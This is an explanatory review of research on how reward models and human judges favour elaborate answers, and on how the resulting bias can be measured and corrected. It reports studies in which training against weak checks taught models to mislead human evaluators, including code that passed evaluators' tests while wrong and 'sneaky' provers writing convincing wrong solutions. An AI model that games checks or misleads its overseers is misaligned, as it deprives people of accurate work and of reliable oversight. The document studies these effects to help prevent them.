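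Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) built *MathTutorBench*, a benchmark of teaching ability. They trained a reward model to score tutors' replies for teaching quality, and it distinguished expert teachers' replies from novices' with high accuracy. They also tested a range of AI models and found that skill at solving problems "does not immediately translate to good teaching". This doesn't mean that the two conflict, since a tutor who can't solve a problem will struggle to find a student's error in it.

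Expert teachers may write shorter replies than novices, or ask more questions, and a reward model could learn to reward these habits instead of usefulness. A tutor trained on its scores might then ask questions even when a student needs a direct answer. RewardBench had a similar problem in mathematics, where correct solutions tended to be shorter.

*From Solver to Tutor* (2026) introduces KMP-Bench, which divides teaching quality into smaller parts. One half of the benchmark gives a model an unfinished tutoring conversation about school mathematics and scores its next reply against six teaching principles. The other half tests separate tutoring skills. Scoring qualities separately could make padding easier to detect than a single vote for the better answer, because a reply can score well on mathematics and badly on fit to the student. But a person or model still has to judge the fit, and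 a score for following a teaching principle doesn't measure what a student learned.

### When fuller explanations help

An explanation can also be too short. If it leaves out a step, students will learn that step only if they can work it out themselves. Without the collisions between water and ice, the lightning lesson would be shorter and easier to remember, but it wouldn't teach students where the charge comes from.

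More detail helps when it fills a gap in the student's understanding, but extra material on other points doesn't make up for that gap. In the podcast experiment, Davis and colleagues added two minutes of material on seven key ideas. In interviews afterward, one student who had received the relevant elaboration still couldn't grasp one of the most important ideas, how positive and negative charges form inside the cloud. A tutor might have discovered this by asking a question first.

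Elaboration may also work better when the student does some of it. Davis and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which students learned more by explaining, imagining or drawing the material than by studying it passively. They also say that an analogy can help when it connects a new idea to something familiar, such as electric current to water flowing through pipes. The tutor has to say where the analogy fails, or the student may wrongly conclude, for example, that current would spill out of a cut wire.

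In the experiment with storm videos, the clips also did less harm when shown after the explanation than before it. The groups were small, and the clips were entertaining rather than technical, but the result suggests that a tutor should explain how waves form before giving the formula for their speed. Telling the student that the formula is optional might also help. Tislar and Steelman describe a study in which seductive details lowered scores only when nobody had told students that the details were irrelevant.

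## What does a model learn when it is trained on such judgments?

Training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behavior, so if raters mildly prefer technical answers, an assistant trained on their choices can become much more technical. Answers can also become more complex even when the only reward is for being correct.

### How a small preference grows

An assistant trained only to raise its score would end up writing whatever kind of answer scores highest. To limit this, developers penalize it for moving away from the model it started as. If π₀ is the starting model and r(y) is the score of an answer y, the usual goal is to find the model π that maximizes

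$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old one's. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting, so with a small β the new model's answers can differ greatly from the old one's.

This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study flattery. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and then a constant rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant cancels when we compare two answers a and b:

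$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \cdot e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

The 54.4% win rate of jargon in real preference data corresponds to a score gap of about 0.18. If β is 0.1, training on that gap multiplies the odds of jargon by about 5.8. A model that starts out using jargon in half its answers, or at odds of 1 to 1, would end up using it in 5.8/6.8, or about 85%, of them. The table gives results for other values.

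| β | Final use of jargon, starting from 50% | Final use of jargon, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 79% |

When β is 1, a model that starts out using jargon 50% of the time ends up using it exactly as often as the raters chose it. Smaller values of β exaggerate the raters' preference.

The calculation assumes that the answers differ only in jargon, that the reward model has learned the raters' score gap exactly, and that training reaches the best possible solution, which real algorithms only approximate. The first assumption may fail because technical answers may contain more knowledge, which an assistant would then also learn to include. The second fails for the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, which gave the plain version the higher score slightly more often. The 85% figure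 therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how any real assistant will behave.

Training with a reward model that scores jargon slightly lower on average can still make an assistant use more of it. Shapira and colleagues show that the result of strong optimization depends on the highest-scoring answers rather than the average score. Suppose that every plain answer scores 0, nine in ten jargon answers score −0.1, and the remaining one scores 0.5. Jargon answers then average −0.04. With β at 1, a model that starts out using jargon in 50% of its answers uses slightly less after training. With β at 0.1, it uses jargon 94% of the time, because training strongly favors the rare high-scoring answers.

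Developers can also use a reward model without further training the assistant, by having the assistant write several answers and showing the user the one that scores highest. If the answers are otherwise equally good, even a slight preference for jargon in the reward model means the user will see an answer with jargon whenever there is one. An assistant that uses jargon half the time will include it in at least one of three answers with probability 7/8.

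There is some evidence of this kind of growth for features other than jargon. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement with a user's false belief above a correction, and that optimizing against those scores changed behavior in every setup they tried. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a study of RLHF in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers.

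### Programs that pass the easy tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In their programming experiment, they trained a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, on problems from APPS, a benchmark with about 34 unit tests per problem.

The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed a substitute reward that approximated those verdicts. In a pilot study, people judging a program had typically written two or three simple tests for it. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as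 two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts they were confident in.

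After the model was trained, the share of programs that the evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct had barely changed. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, their false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after the training, but with so few people the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.049).

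The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one example, the starting model put the main logic in a separate function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model's program had no helper functions and used nested loops and conditions. It passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, yet it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

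The reward depended only on the two tests, so nothing in it favored complexity. The programs also had too little structure, so they are not quite a case of apparent sophistication. A class hierarchy for reversing a string, by contrast, looks expert because it has so much structure.

It is also unclear how much the code's complexity contributed to the evaluators' mistakes. They checked programs with a few simple tests, and training had rewarded passing simple tests, so the remaining errors were mostly ones that such tests miss. The false positive rate would probably have risen even if the code had been easy to read. Wen and colleagues think the two effects worked together, because evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests.

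The researchers also trained a model to pass all the tests instead of the easiest two, and had people judge its programs for 160 of the problems. More of the programs were correct, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the weak reward. Evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. A more thorough check therefore removed most of the harm, at least in tasks where someone could write 34 tests.

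### A dispute over the experiment

Other researchers later examined the study's code and found problems that the paper doesn't mention. In the programming experiment, the software cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which shortened about 30% to 35% of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens.

Both limits could favor dense code. A program that runs past the limit loses its ending and probably fails, so training could reward a model for saving space by leaving out helper functions. A model given only part of a problem may also add conditions for cases that part doesn't specify. The two signs of poor readability may have the same cause. If we calculate cyclomatic complexity one function at a time, moving a helper function's code into the main program raises the main program's score without adding any decisions.

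The critics didn't rerun the programming experiment, and they conceded that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of its effect. They objected more strongly to the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In that half, human judges' false positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points. The critics found that the model saw only the opening of each story during training, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so training could teach the model to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

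For one of the two reward models in that half of the study, the critics repeated the training with full stories, a newer model, and instructions to reason before answering. In the original setup, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. With these changes, accuracy rose above 70%. When the critics cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text. The critics didn't repeat the human judgments, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers.

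Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because they wanted to simulate supervisors who can't check everything, such as a person with three minutes to read a long story. They also pointed out that they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and that widely used training software often cuts off long texts.

The reply is a reasonable defense of the weak reward, since real raters do miss things. It is less convincing as a defense of limiting what the model could read, since a developer would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. The programming result is more convincing. It is decent evidence that a reward based on weak checks produces errors that people miss, but weaker evidence that such a reward makes code more complex, because the length limit could have caused the complexity.

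### Correct solutions that are hard to check

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, many wrong programs earned the reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that solutions can become harder to read even when the reward is accurate. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

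The researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments across this and other training methods. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people were slower on solutions from the trained model and made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

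The formula for training makes this result a little surprising. Two correct solutions earn the same reward, so the score gap between them is 0 and training multiplies their relative odds by e⁰ = 1. Long solutions should become more common relative to short ones only if they are correct more often. Suppose a model writes both kinds equally often, and 60% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones are correct. However small β is, the share of long solutions can't rise above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. When a judge prefers jargon, no such limit applies to the share of answers that use it.

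The share of long solutions can rise much higher on hard problems. If only 1% of short solutions are correct and 20% of long ones are, it can reach 95%. This may partly explain why, in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, though such problems may also be harder to judge. Solving a problem in several ways plausibly gets more answers right, but that doesn't explain why the solutions became unintelligible. Real training only approximates the formula, and a model can develop strange habits that aren't penalized when only the final answer is checked.

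Some training algorithms themselves make responses longer. Kadam notes that GRPO, which developers often use with checkable rewards, has a known flaw that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. The original version divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the number of tokens in it, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a 100-token one. As a result, the model learns less strongly to avoid long wrong answers.

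### Writing for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller model called the verifier. In the main version, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The two take turns over several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions the prover has written so far.
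2. The prover practices two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once soon stops working. This is meant to make the helpful prover write solutions that a weak reader can really check.

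By the end of training, people judged the correctness of the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as that of the starting model's, and the prover had become much more accurate. OpenAI reports that the prover gained half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. The difference is an example of a *legibility tax*, the accuracy a developer gives up for solutions that people can check.

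The more legible solution is sometimes the longer one, as with the two proofs about the cube root of 2. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model solved it in two terse lines. After five rounds, the helpful prover named each person in turn, stated how the ages were related and then multiplied.

The size of the verifier mattered too. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a capable verifier can follow steps that people can't. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable. One solution to the problem about ages began with repeated promises to define "useful concepts" and introduce "useful notations", then treated the ages as sums of money and gave the answer that somebody had paid 385 dollars. The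 correct answer is 45 years. This is a single sample, and Kirchner and colleagues may not have found the best settings for so small a verifier, but it shows that when the checker is too weak to follow the mathematics, training can produce a solution that uses the vocabulary of a careful explanation without explaining the answer.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over time. In an early round, it discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of calculating how many glasses were left. In a later round, it calculated how much two roommates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, with each gallon covering 400. Its only error was to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led it to round up to four gallons instead of three and charge each roommate $100 instead of $75. In a pilot study, people caught fewer of the later mistakes, but there were only ten participants, and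 they judged the rounds in order over a month, so they may have just grown tired.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. This is closest to ordinary training on a reward model's scores. They continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then retrained the verifier on its mistakes. The verifier usually became harder to fool, but in the same flawed pilot, the solutions did not become clearly easier for people to judge. Knowing which answers were correct seems to have been important to the method, and nobody has recorded correct answers to many of the questions that students ask a tutor.

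### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The model in these experiments had to solve a problem and explain it in the same text, which may have lowered its accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn the first one's rough work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with small models. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then a "translator" to rewrite the solver's work for a weaker verifier without changing the final answer.

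| Method | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. The comparison probably makes the ordinary game look worse than it is, because Kim and Lee's version of it didn't let the prover reason before writing its solution. They also didn't test the translated solutions on people, although they report that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured.

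This division of labor suits tutoring, because a model can use advanced methods to find an answer and then explain it at the student's level. But the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and then a clear explanation helps only if it makes the mistake easier to see. A verifier checks only whether a solution is convincing and correct, and neither study measured whether anyone learned from the solutions.

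### Bloated proofs

Formal mathematics is a cleaner test of whether checkable rewards lead to needless complexity, because Lean can confirm that a shorter proof is still valid. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) studied proofs by models that had been rewarded only when Lean accepted their proofs. One of these models, Seed-Prover, solved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a 4,357-line Lean proof, 16 times as long as the version in ordinary language.

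Formal proofs spell out steps that people skip, so some of this length was necessary. To find out how much was unnecessary, Gu and colleagues trained a model to shorten proofs and used Lean to check every attempt. They measured length in tokens.

| Source of the proofs | Average reduction in length |
|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly competition problems | 87% |
| PutnamBench, university competition problems | 57% |
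| Seed-Prover's olympiad proofs | 49% |

One Putnam proof shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. Even before the model ran, a simple program had shortened the miniF2F proofs by about 10% and the PutnamBench proofs by about 7% by deleting steps that had no effect and were therefore strictly needless complexity.

The rest of the reduction is harder to interpret, because a very short Lean proof may call a powerful automatic procedure that hides the argument from a reader. Gu and colleagues plausibly attribute the proofs' unnecessary length to the reward, but they didn't compare the same models before and after training. The models may have learned to write long proofs from their earlier training data, and the reward then did nothing to discourage it.

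### Code that grows worse as it grows

With code, the problem becomes most visible when a model has to build on its own earlier work. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 AI coding agents 36 programming projects, each with three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent received new requirements and had to extend the code it had written. For example, a tool that searched Python files later had to search files in other languages too.

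Orlanski and colleagues measured two problems. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. They weight each function by its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length in lines. Suppose a program has one 100-line function of complexity 16 and ten 9-line functions of complexity 2. The large function has a weight of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones have 2 × 3 = 6 each, or 60 together, so erosion is 160/220, or 73%.

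The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as code from 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' projects, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers chose many of the wasteful patterns by looking at what agents tend to write. The human projects also had different purposes.

This is again mostly the opposite of the class hierarchy. Agents tended to patch new conditions into functions that were already large, instead of dividing the work among smaller ones, which tests can't detect. But the study didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't establish that rewards based on tests caused the problem. Differences between model families suggest that it isn't inevitable:

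| Model | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% |

OpenAI's later models wrote much cleaner code than its earlier ones, while Anthropic's later models wrote slightly less clean code. These models all predate the best ones of late 2026. In tests of 13 more recent models, Kadam found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code, which is evidence against the idea that code gets steadily messier as training continues. Kadam also notes that nobody seems to have measured whether models that reason longer write longer code.

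In Orlanski and colleagues' study, agents given instructions about code quality started with code that was up to a third less verbose, but it then deteriorated just as fast as without them. Each stage also cost about 12% more, and the agents passed slightly fewer stages.

Rewarding simplicity alone causes a different problem. Kadam's review describes models that learned to write trivial programs when rewarded only by an automatic measure of code quality, because a program that does almost nothing contains little for the measure to penalize. Gu and colleagues avoided this in their work on proofs by rewarding a shortened proof only if Lean still accepted it.

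## How can the preference be measured and corrected?

Although Lean can confirm that a shortened proof still works, no program can do the same for whether a shortened explanation still teaches. A tutoring team that suspects its judge of rewarding apparent sophistication therefore has to measure the preference with answers written for that purpose. It has to measure again after any correction, because the correction can make the judge penalize complexity that students need.

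### Four answers to each question

For each question, the team writes a simple and an elaborate version of a correct answer, and does the same for a wrong one. Suppose a 12-year-old asks how much a £40 jacket costs with 25% off:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | 25% is a quarter. A quarter of £40 is £10, so you pay £40 − £10 = £30. | 25% is a quarter. A quarter of £40 is £8, so you pay £40 − £8 = £32. |
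| **Elaborate** | Define the discount operator D(x) = x − 0.25x on ℝ. Since 0.25 · 40 = 10, D(40) = 40 − 10 = 30, or £30. | Define the discount operator D(x) = x − 0.25x on ℝ. Since 0.25 · 40 = 8, D(40) = 40 − 8 = 32, or £32. |

Both wrong answers contain the same mistake, and all four answers are about equally long. Experts who didn't write the answers check which are correct and whether the elaborate versions contain needless complexity. These experts need to know who is asking, because notation that only confuses a 12-year-old might be the point of the lesson for a university student.

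Length is harder to match in code. The class hierarchy for reversing a string can't be as short as `s[::-1]`, but the team can add a fifth answer that gives the one-line version and then a long explanation in plain words. If the judge rates that answer as highly as the hierarchy, length probably explains most of the preference.

The judge sees two answers at a time, in random order, and chooses between them. A human judge should see only one pair per question, because comparing more versions of the same answer would reveal the mistake.

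Liu and colleagues also crossed correctness with style for RM-Bench, but they varied length and formatting instead of jargon. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the style and substance of 600 ideas from machine learning papers, using a language model to write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, while others removed the substance or added logical flaws. People who checked a sample of the style-only versions found that 92.5% preserved the scientific substance, but only 87.5% of the most heavily hyped ones did. A team that skips the expert check may therefore mistake some differences in content for differences in style.

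### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team tests an AI judge on 200 questions, using five of the six possible pairings. All the results in this table are invented:

| Pair | Outcome counted | Questions | Share | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple correct, elaborate correct | Judge picks elaborate | 124 | 62% | 55% to 69% |
| Simple correct, simple wrong | Judge picks wrong | 36 | 18% | 13% to 23% |
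| Simple correct, elaborate wrong | Judge picks wrong | 58 | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| Elaborate correct, elaborate wrong | Judge picks wrong | 50 | 25% | 19% to 31% |
| Simple wrong, elaborate wrong | Judge picks elaborate | 134 | 67% | 60% to 74% |

For a share p of n questions, the approximate 95% range is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When both answers are correct, this gives 0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or 55% to 69%. The whole range is above 50%, so the judge clearly prefers elaboration. The target is close to 0% rather than 50%, because the experts have confirmed that the complexity is needless for this learner, and a good judge would nearly always choose the simple answer.

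The elaborate wrong answer beats the simple correct one on 29% of questions. A simple wrong answer also wins on 18%, so elaboration accounts for 11 points. To find the range for that difference, the team compares the two results question by question. Suppose that on b = 32 questions the judge chose the wrong answer only when it was elaborate, and on c = 10 only when it was simple. The difference is then

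$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.11 \pm 0.06$$

or about 5 to 17 points. Elaboration helps wrong answers win, although the judge still picks the simple correct answer 71% of the time.

When both answers are elaborate, neither has an advantage in style, yet the judge picks the wrong one on 25% of questions, compared with 18% when both are simple. If a larger test confirmed that gap, it would suggest that elaboration also makes errors harder to find. Correcting the judge's preference for elaborate answers wouldn't solve that part of the problem.

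Halving these ranges would take four times as many questions, or 800. Asking three people to judge each pair makes the verdicts steadier, but it narrows the ranges less than increasing the number of questions from 200 to 600 would, because votes on the same question tend to agree.

The team needs the results on wrong answers even if it cares only about style, because a judge that chose at random would show no preference for elaboration. Ji and colleagues found something similar in a model trained to review scientific papers. In one setting, its scores hardly changed with style, but it never scored a better idea above a worse one.

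### Adjusting rankings for style

A team that already has thousands of votes can estimate the effect of style without writing new answers. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1\Delta_1 + \gamma_2\Delta_2 + \cdots\big)$$

Each model has a strength β. Each Δ is a difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give that difference. The regression finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes, and β alone determines the ranking. Li and his coauthors measured style by length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They divided each difference by the two answers' total, so a 20-token gap counts for more between answers of 20 and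 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest weight. In the adjusted ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The adjustment can remove credit for real quality because the regression doesn't account for why longer answers win. In another invented example, tutor A beats tutor B in 70% of votes, a gap of 0.85 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The regression attributes 0.5 of that to A's longer answers, and the remaining 0.35 corresponds to a win rate of 59%. That is the fairer figure if the extra length is padding, but it understates A's quality if the extra length comes from steps that students need. Li and his coauthors acknowledge this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning may improve an answer as well as lengthen it.

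A later analysis did not find that adjustment improves rankings. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous models. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. If the adjustment had mainly removed bias, we might expect the new ranking to agree better with tests of ability. Instead, its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw ranking. Adjusting for formatting alone gave 0.70, which could easily differ from 0.72 by chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

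Their language measures are the closest this method has come to measuring jargon. An increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning. Technical terms can increase variety, but so can good writing or a more specific answer. Standard formulas for reading difficulty hardly predicted the votes, which is some evidence against a general preference for difficult prose.

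This correction takes little work, and a team can add any feature it can count. *MedArena* (2026), for example, included citations when it analyzed doctors' votes. A tutoring team could add a count of terms above a student's level, which none of these regressions included. But the method corrects only a ranking. It doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on them would still learn the voters' preferences.

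### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct the reward model itself without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. To find the part of h that tracks length, the researchers took correct solutions to grade-school math problems, had a language model make them wordier, and computed the average difference between the lists for the wordy and concise versions. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along p:

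$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If h were just (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected list would be (0, 4), so the score could no longer depend on the first number.

One study tested whether five reward models scored a correct solution above a wrong one. The correct solutions were either concise, averaging 171 words, or wordy, averaging 477, while the wrong ones averaged 184. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise but usually chose it when it was wordy, so the model was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less accurate when the correct solution was wordy. The correction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and wordy solutions for both kinds of bias.

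The correction also reduced two other biases. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, and removing the matching direction made this drop smaller. The correction made three of the models less sensitive to the order of a question's options.

Sycophancy was hard to correct. Even on questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor or penalize the writing styles of particular language models, a bias they consider too complex for a linear correction.

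The length correction slightly lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each math problem, the share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Fein and colleagues didn't test jargon, but the team could compute a direction from its own pairs of simple and elaborate correct answers, then use the wrong answers to check for side effects. Jargon might behave like length, because it is easy to see on the page, or like agreement, because technical terms often accompany knowledge and a reward model may represent the two together.

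### Changing the training data

Retraining on counterexamples, which brought reward models' preference for jargon down to about the human level, requires new preference data. *Patterning in Practice* instead reweights the data a developer already has. The method estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then gives more weight to pairs that should help when style points against correctness. It reverses the recorded choice in about 5% of pairs, where the calculated weight is negative. These are the results in percent for the version with the largest gain on hard pairs:

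| Subject | Easy, before | Easy, after | Normal, before | Normal, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 88.7 | 77.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 | 73.2 | 52.2 | 52.9 | 29.1 | 29.4 |

In math, the model gained 14 points when the wrong answer was more elaborate and lost 11 points when the correct answer was more elaborate. It became less biased toward elaborate answers but no better at recognizing correct mathematics. Its results in code barely changed.

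*CoLD* (2025) corrects length bias in reward models that grade mathematics step by step. It uses a length penalty and a trained estimate of the bias. It reports that the corrected models are better at selecting correct solutions, so correcting the bias can improve accuracy as well as change the models' preferences.

### Training a model to write simpler code

A developer can also train the assistant directly to write simpler code. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, collected programs that passed every test for problems in the APPS benchmark. For each problem, they paired the programs with the lowest and highest cyclomatic complexity, which gave 3,392 pairs. They then trained six small models in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the simpler program. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make the simpler program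 more likely relative to the complex one, without a separate reward model.

The table shows how often a correct program was simpler than the benchmark's own solution, for the three largest models:

| Model | Before training | Imitation | DPO | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 33.8% | 98.7% | 59.9% | 98.0% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 45.7% | 96.9% | 68.9% | 97.5% |

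Imitation training alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and it took a little over two hours on four GPUs. Training for simplicity doesn't seem to have made these models' programs less correct. Before training, Qwen solved 20.8% of the test problems in at least one of five attempts. After imitation training, it produced a program that was both correct and simpler than the benchmark's on 22.8% of the problems. Practice on any correct programs might have helped as much, though, and training on pairs chosen for correctness raised the share of problems solved to 27.0%.

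Despite the paper's title, Yin and colleagues chose the preferred programs with a measuring tool rather than by asking people. Cyclomatic complexity also misses the class hierarchy for reversing a string, because the hierarchy's methods have no branches. In a separate experiment, they preferred shorter programs, which would catch the hierarchy but might favor cryptic one-liners. They didn't ask anyone whether the resulting code was easier to read.

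Every program in their pairs was correct, so models couldn't learn to gain simplicity by giving up correctness. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested a similar restriction on rewards, comparing rewarding brevity in all answers with rewarding it only in correct ones. The second method produced shorter, more accurate answers. When wrong answers could also earn the reward, a short wrong answer could receive about the same reward as a long correct one.

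### Better judging

All these methods take the judgments as given or replace them with a formula. A team can also change who judges and what they have to decide.

Raters with subject knowledge should be harder to impress, but they are expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid experts $250 an hour. At that rate, one expert spending three minutes on each of the 800 answers in the four-answer test would cost $10,000. The expertise also has to match the question closely. In a small experiment for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed their disagreements with a model's ratings and adopted the model's view more often on questions near their specialty than on questions squarely within it. None of this work tested whether matched experts resist jargon in AI answers.

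A team can also have raters decide which answers are correct before they consider style, so that a wrong answer can't beat a correct one on presentation. The rater still has to find the error, but asking about correctness may itself weaken the effect of style, as the neuroscience experiments suggested. The experts for *Multimodal RewardBench* judged the correctness of each answer separately. After the benchmark's team improved the instructions, the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When judges rated accuracy separately from other qualities, the judgments of AI models improved, but those of crowd workers did not improve significantly.

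A rubric could target needless complexity by having judges identify what a reader could delete without losing correctness, required generality or performance. The team could check their answers, at least for code, by deleting those parts and running the tests again. Nobody seems to have tested such a rubric against a simple choice between answers. General warnings about style are not enough. When Ji and colleagues told AI judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, the share of pairs in which a plainly written strong idea outscored a dressed-up weak one rose only from 55% to 57%. It rose to 90% when they used a small model trained to identify the style of each idea and warn the judge about it.

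Long rubrics can also make judgments worse. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers assessed AI-written legal documents of three intended levels of quality. Their choices between pairs of documents matched the intended order far better than their rubric scores did, with average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15, and took less than half the time. Law may differ from tutoring, and quality in these documents was closely tied to length, so a preference for a certain length could have helped the lawyers' choices match the intended order. Still, the result is a reason to keep the direct choice and add one question about needless complexity, instead of replacing the choice with a long checklist.

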